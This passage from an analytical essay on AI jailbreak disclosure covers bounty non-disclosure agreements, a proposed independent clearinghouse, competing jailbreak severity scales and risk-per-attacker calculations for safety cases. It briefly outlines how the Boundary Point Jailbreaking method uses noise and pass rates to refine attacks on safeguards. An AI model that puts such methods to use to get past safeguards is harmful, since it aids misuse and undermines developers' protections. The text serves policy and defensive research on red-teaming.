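A tester can therefore have money or the freedom to publish, but not both. Some seem to have decided the money isn't worth it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News user who was interested in the GPT-5.5 bounty but thought that signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask". Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, told them she couldn't see why anyone would sign one to tell a company what was wrong with it. These comments are evidence of reluctance, but they don't establish how many capable testers have stayed away or what they would have found.

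Developers have a serious argument for secrecy. Anyone who reads about a universal bypass of a model's biology safeguards can use it until the developer blocks it, and even then it may still work on another company's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing too early could cause real harm, and they would let agreements keep full prompts and harmful answers secret permanently. They object to agreements that also prevent a tester from saying, long after the fix, that she found a universal bypass. The risk that a bypass still works elsewhere is a good reason to keep the prompt from the public, but it is an equally good reason to send it to other developers, which the present agreements don't clearly allow.

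They think Anthropic opened its hacking programme because of outside pressure, not because hacking is the lesser danger. Anthropic announced the programme on the day the export controls ended, which supports their view. But security researchers have had established practices for reporting and publishing flaws for decades, whereas researchers who study dangerous viruses have long accepted limits on what they publish. Anthropic might have treated the two subjects differently even without the dispute.

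Fear of lawsuits may give developers another reason to keep quiet. In the simplest version of Shavell's model, companies know the risks they create, and the threat of paying for harm makes them more careful. But a real company can choose to know less, and it has a reason to, because victims could use its records against it in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this as one explanation for SpaceXAI's silence. They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, but withdrew its support after public criticism. Anthropic opposed the bill.

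That is evidence that liability worries OpenAI, but it doesn't show that any company has ignored a report to protect itself in court. The silence is well documented, but the motive is a guess, because an understaffed safety team would also send only an automated reply.

### Taking the decision away from developers

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes developers could make immediately. Each company would publish its grading rules in enough detail for an expert to apply them, accept reports all year and let testers appeal to an independent specialist. If the company overruled the specialist, its leaders would have to sign off, and the decision would be counted in published totals. A developer that habitually under-graded reports would therefore damage its reputation. Non-disclosure agreements would let testers inform governments and other affected developers.

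The longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse. A tester would submit a bypass there once. Specialists would grade it under common rules, and the clearinghouse would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would have a limited period to fix it, after which the tester could publish an account and collect a bounty that the developers had jointly funded. The clearinghouse would also publish how many bypasses it had received for each model, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

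The model for this is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. No single company can keep a flaw secret once the centre knows about it. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into the centre's existing process. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already have an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the public doesn't know how much they use it.

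A clearinghouse would make it harder for developers to excuse themselves by pointing to one another's models, because every developer would receive the same report and deadline on the same day.

The clearinghouse would also create new risks. It would hold a collection of working bypasses that criminals and foreign governments would want to steal. It would need specialists in weapons and hacking, and the developers who paid for them might try to influence the grades. AI developers would also find it harder than software companies do to tell when a fix is finished, because a small change of wording may revive a bypass, while a repaired software flaw usually stays repaired. A fixed deadline could lead developers to rush out a classifier that blocks a good deal of harmless work along with the reported technique. The published totals would therefore need to include wrongly blocked requests, because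 the developer with the quickest fixes might be the one that refuses the most.

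## Standards that combine bypass with capability gain

A clearinghouse would need common rules to grade bypasses, and several groups have proposed some. Most of the proposals cover both how well a bypass works and what an attacker gains from it.

Testers have to measure both bypass and capability. If they judged by bypass alone, every model would fail, because no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof of this in June 2026, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* Testers also can't rely on capability alone, because a very capable model may be well or badly protected. Davies found that differences in capability explain only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks (an R² of 0.097).

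### Anthropic's severity scale

At the start of July 2026, just after Fable 5 came back, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers only hacking. A grader scores a jailbreak on four axes, and the total determines its level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

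Capability gain is measured against the tools an attacker already has, such as scanners and published attack programs. The top score of 4 goes to a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a model lists fifty supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify the real ones.

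Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works for. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0. A broad technique lets an attacker hit many targets and is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack.

Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. Here, skill means skill with language models, whereas capability gain is about skill in hacking. A jailbreak that takes hours of prompting might still be very useful to expert hackers, while one that works the first time might help only beginners.

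Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique that is already public gets the maximum score, and one that a trusted tester keeps confidential gets 0. A tester who publishes a jailbreak therefore raises its score, even though the model hasn't changed.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. Anthropic assigns CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a harmless example of SQL injection (an attack that slips commands into a database query) from common tutorials.

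Graders may raise the final level above the calculated one but may not lower it. Anthropic says they might raise it if the jailbreak produced something dangerous in itself, such as a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it if developers have no quick way to block the jailbreak, or if it is much worse in combination with another unrepaired weakness. The rule stops a developer from lowering an embarrassing score after calculating it, but the developer can still score the axes too leniently.

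Adding the scores makes sense if one point on any axis multiplies the danger by the same amount, since adding logarithms is a way of multiplying. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", but a point may not multiply the danger equally on every axis. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4, and a point of capability gain makes a jailbreak ten times as dangerous while a point on any other axis doubles the danger. A jailbreak that scores 1 for capability gain and 4 on each of the other three axes totals 13. One that scores 4 for capability gain and a combined 2 on the others totals 6, but the two are about equally dangerous, since 10 × 2¹² is 40,960 and 10⁴ × 2² is 40,000. A grader could use discretion to raise the second score, but only after noticing the problem.

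### When the baseline moves

If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational, whatever it would have scored on the other axes. The reasoning is that a technique that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities is harmless however many people use it.

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that found the flaw in December 2021 would count as severe, but one that finds it today is rated CJS-0 because "the baseline moved".

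Measuring capability gain is a sensible way to rate an answer, but it can badly underrate a bypass that would also work on flaws no scanner knows about. Responsible testers often choose old flaws because an unknown flaw in real software is dangerous to keep on a laptop. A grader who looks only at the old flaw will find no capability gain and stop scoring before considering how broadly the bypass works.

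The Amazon bypass's rating could depend almost entirely on how hard the test code was. According to Anthropic's comparison with other models, the bypass gave no capability gain. If a test on harder code had shown even a small gain, the grader would have had to score the other axes too, and discoverability would have been very high because programmers ask models to fix code every day.

It isn't clear whether graders may use their discretion to raise a level once a zero has ended the scoring. It would be safer to score capability gain on the hardest task a technique unlocks, and to allow a zero only after someone has tried that technique on hard tasks.

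### Other ways to score a jailbreak

CNAS proposed its own four axes while Fable 5 was still offline. Universality is the range of requests that a jailbreak unblocks. Depth is whether it works for only a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long agentic task. Unlocks refers to how dangerous the resulting help is, including whether the harm would be possible without it. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

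Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth. This is a gap because an attacker who can keep an agent unblocked for hours may be able to have it carry out the whole attack, while one who can get only a single answer has to do most of the work himself.

CNAS doesn't weight its axes or combine them into a total score. Officials would use the axes to match their response to the risk, by patching the jailbreak, restricting access to users with verified identities or, at the extreme, cutting off public access. They could also help the likely targets defend themselves, which works even if the attacker used a model that nobody can withdraw.

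0din, which pays bounties for jailbreaks, uses an exact formula. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives a score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*)

Here *V* is the share of tested AI companies whose models the jailbreak affects, *M* is the share of tested models it affects, *R* is the share of forbidden subjects it works on, and *F* is the average quality of the answers, from 0 to 1. In 0din's example, a jailbreak scores 6.95 if it covers three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average quality of 0.8.

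0din tries to exclude empty answers. In one of its tests, general laboratory details earn credit only in proportion to the number of essential ingredients the answer includes. But the formula has no term for what an attacker could already do. For example, one of the five standard tests is to make a model reproduce part of the first Harry Potter book, which most public libraries have. A jailbreak that worked across every company, model and subject with a quality of 0.8 would score 9.4 even if every answer was already available in a library.

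0din sets a minimum difficulty for the bypass. A technique has to work on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Command R, because 0din thinks those models break content rules too easily.

| | Anthropic | CNAS | 0din |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the answer | Capability gain over existing tools | Unlocks, including whether the harm was otherwise out of reach | Quality, with no baseline |
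| Range | Breadth across targets and tasks | Universality across requests and subjects | Subjects, models and companies affected |
| Ease of use by others | Ease of weaponization and discoverability | Diffusion | Not scored |
| Long tasks | Not scored separately | Depth | Not scored |
| Result | Level from 0 to 4 | No total | Score from 0 to 10 |

A jailbreak that works on ten companies' models could score very differently under 0din's formula and Anthropic's scale. Under 0din's formula, each extra company raises the score. Under Anthropic's scale, a developer might argue that its own model adds nothing because the other nine give the same answer. That argument is circular if the other models give the answer only because of the same jailbreak, so a fair baseline should include only what they provide without it.

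Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system in November that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match Anthropic's first three axes. The resemblance is unsurprising because Anthropic was drafting its scale with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and all four companies belong to the Forum. It is unclear whether any developer has adopted the Forum's system or how much it differs from Anthropic's draft.

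Even if every Forum member adopted the system, it would leave out some important developers. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told Congress in June that the six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That list does not include SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to bypass in FAR.AI's tests, or the Chinese companies that make the best open models.

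### Safety cases

A severity scale applies to jailbreaks that have already been found, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge the whole safeguard, including its vulnerability to undiscovered bypasses.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already use evidence of both capability and bypass to make decisions about safeguards, but in separate steps. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), each member has published a framework that sets capability thresholds. If a model reaches a threshold and could enable serious harm without more protection, the developer adds safeguards. Red-teaming can then help determine whether those safeguards are good enough.

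In a safety case, the developer combines bypass and capability gain in one argument. The AI Security Institute's principles for safeguard evaluation provide much of the outline. Developers define what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, collect evidence that they work, and plan how to reassess them after release. They must then justify the claim that all this is sufficient. Red-team results are only part of the evidence, so a low bypass rate alone doesn't justify that claim.

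Clymer and colleagues' example goes further by turning the evidence into an estimate of risk. The hypothetical developer's red team estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and the developer puts that estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the extra effort would discourage misuse.

Suppose red-teamers need 50 hours to get reliable help with a weapon, and experts estimate that 5% of would-be attackers could and would do that much work before they gave up or the developer closed their accounts. The chance that an attacker gets past the safeguard is then 5%. That figure depends on both the red team's hours and the experts' judgement about attackers, and the judgement is much harder to check.

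The developer can update the estimate after release. If someone finds a way to do the same work in two hours, many more attackers may succeed, and the estimated risk rises before anyone gets hurt. Boundary Point Jailbreaking shows how this could happen. As CNAS explains, the method starts by adding random noise to a batch of forbidden requests so that some get through. The attacker uses the share that gets through as a score, then gradually removes the noise while improving the attack. Attackers previously lacked this feedback, because a refusal doesn't show how close a request came to succeeding. A developer who based a safety case on the older methods would need to redo the estimate.

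### Risk per attacker

The simplest version of the calculation needs three numbers. Let *b* be the chance that an attacker bypasses the safeguard, *s*₁ the chance that an attack succeeds with the model's help, and *s*₀ the chance that it succeeds without that help. An attacker who gets past the safeguard succeeds with probability *s*₁, and one who doesn't succeeds with probability *s*₀. The overall chance of success is therefore

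*b* × *s*₁ + (1 − *b*) × *s*₀ = *s*₀ + *b* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀).

Without the model it would be *s*₀, so the risk that the model adds per attacker is

*b* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀).

The term in brackets is the capability gain, and red-teamers try to estimate *b*. If either is zero, the model adds no risk. The following numbers are invented. Safeguard A gives weak protection to a weak model, and safeguard B gives strong protection to a powerful one.

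| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bypass (*b*) | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Chance of success without help (*s*₀) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Chance of success with help (*s*₁) | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| Capability gain (*s*₁ − *s*₀) | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Added risk per attacker | 0.0006 | 0.0015 |
| Extra successful attacks per 10,000 attackers | 6 | 15 |

Attackers bypass A's safeguard twelve times as often as B's, but B carries two and a half times the risk. B's developer would have to cut the chance of a bypass from 5% to 2% to bring the risk down to A's level. Attack success rate alone would wrongly make B look far safer than A, while capability gain alone would overstate B's risk as thirty times A's because it leaves out B's stronger safeguard.

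The comparison assumes that both models attract the same number of attackers. If B's safeguard discouraged all but 3,000 people from trying, while 10,000 tried A, B would lead to about 4.5 extra successful attacks and A to 6. The attacks might also differ in severity, so a full estimate would multiply each total by the harm per successful attack.

*b* is the chance of a bypass across everything an attacker tries, not on a single prompt. If B's 5% were the chance per attempt, and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of a bypass. The added risk would be about 0.019, nearly thirteen times the figure in the table. A complete estimate should also include attackers who get harmful help without a bypass, like the thief with the stolen payment software, so *b* has to mean the chance of getting the help by any route.

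Averages can also mislead, because the people who are best at getting past a safeguard may gain the most from the answers. Suppose that 90% of B's attackers are novices with a 1% chance of a bypass and a capability gain of 0.02, and the other 10% are skilled, with a 41% chance and a gain of 0.12. The averages are still 5% and 0.03. But the novices contribute 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00018 to the risk per attacker, and the skilled group contributes 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.12 = 0.00492. The total is 0.0051, more than three times the figure in the table. A developer should estimate the risk separately for each kind of attacker before adding the results. This is also a reason to recruit people of different skill levels for red-teaming and trials of capability gain.

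### Who sets the baseline

All these calculations depend on the baseline *s*₀, and whoever chooses it can change the result without changing the model. Anthropic's draft includes "comparable publicly deployed resources" in the baseline. In the Fable 5 dispute, the company's baseline included its own Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, and a developer that counts its own earlier models can use one release to justify the next.

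The same thing can happen across an industry. Suppose regulators allow a new model if it raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than 0.005 over the best model already available. If ten companies release models in turn and each adds 0.005, every release passes, but the attacker's chance rises from 0.001 to 0.051, or 51 times what it was. Weak safeguards can have a similar effect without any progress in capability, since each company can cite the others' models as already available.

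Defenders of a moving baseline can reply that it reflects the attacker's real options. If he can already download a free model that finds the same flaws, blocking his request on another model won't stop him, but it will inconvenience programmers who want to repair those flaws. If the baseline were fixed at the world before AI, evaluators would blame each new model for help that has been available for years.

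One answer is to calculate the gain both for each new model and for all the models together. An official deciding about the tenth model needs to know that it adds 0.005 to the risk from a successful bypass, while a legislator making rules for the industry needs to know that the ten models together have added 0.05. Developers could publish both figures, with the date and a list of the tools they used for comparison.

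It would also help to count only alternatives that nobody can withdraw, such as libraries, scanners and open models that people have already downloaded. This would exclude a competitor's closed model, because its developer could soon repair the safeguard.

That rule would make decisions to release open models very important. Davies reports that open models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and each release could permanently raise the baseline for everyone else. Regulators would therefore need to judge an open model by the total help it gives attackers, not only by how much more it gives than the previous open model.

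To avoid the problem, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, made up entirely of defences that other developers already use in their products. A standard like this gives developers a reason to improve when a competitor has good safeguards, without letting them use a competitor's bad safeguards as an excuse. It also requires no estimate of *s*₀. The drawback is that a developer with a weak model might have to install expensive defences that prevent very little harm, so a minimum standard works best when it applies only above some level of capability.

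### Developers who grade themselves

A scale can't settle a dispute if the developer scores every axis itself. A published scale is still better than the unpublished rules that Gleave and his co-authors object to, because outsiders can see which score to challenge. But they may not have the access needed to test capability gain, the axis that can end the scoring.

Resilient Cyber compares developers who do their own grading to software vendors who rate their own vulnerabilities, and recommends that an independent body do the work instead. It favours OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks and is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. That project covers much more than jailbreaks, including attacks that corrupt a model's training data. The article's writer is a founding member of the project and so has an interest in the recommendation, but the argument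 for independence applies whichever body ends up managing the scale.

Official graders might not be impartial. Under CNAS's proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would run the process, and the agency had reportedly pressed for export controls on Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. A sensible compromise would be to have the developer and an outside specialist score the same jailbreak separately and publish both results. If their scores often differed by two levels, the scale would need clearer rules before anyone used it to decide whether a model could stay on sale.

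### False precision

A scale like this has already caused problems in software security. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and for years US government agencies used its scores to decide how quickly to repair them. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that measuring risk by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing flaws at random. The scores don't account for whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected machine. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a method that considers this kind of context.

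A jailbreak score could have the same weakness, because a technique is far more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries. Organisations could adjust the score for their own systems, but Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because few did so with CVSS.

Anthropic's five levels imply less precision than 0din's score of 6.95. But a rough scale can still mislead if a law attaches serious consequences to one of its levels. If regulators suspended every model with a CJS-3 jailbreak, they could take a product off the market because of a disagreement over one point on one axis.

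The risk calculation is even more open to this objection because its inputs are so uncertain. Methods for testing safeguards are still developing, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) called the field "nascent". Trials of capability gain often have very wide margins of error. If B's gain could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.1, the added risk per attacker would be between 0.00015 and 0.005, so B could be four times safer than A or eight times more dangerous. Reporting only the 0.0015 would hide this uncertainty.

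The calculation is still useful because it shows what the developer needs to find out. With a 5% chance of a bypass, B is riskier than A only if its gain is above 0.012. A trial might not measure the gain exactly, but it might show that the gain is well above or below that figure. If it can't, the developer could look for cheaper ways to reduce the chance of a bypass. Cutting that chance to 0.6% would bring B's risk to A's level even if the gain were 0.1.
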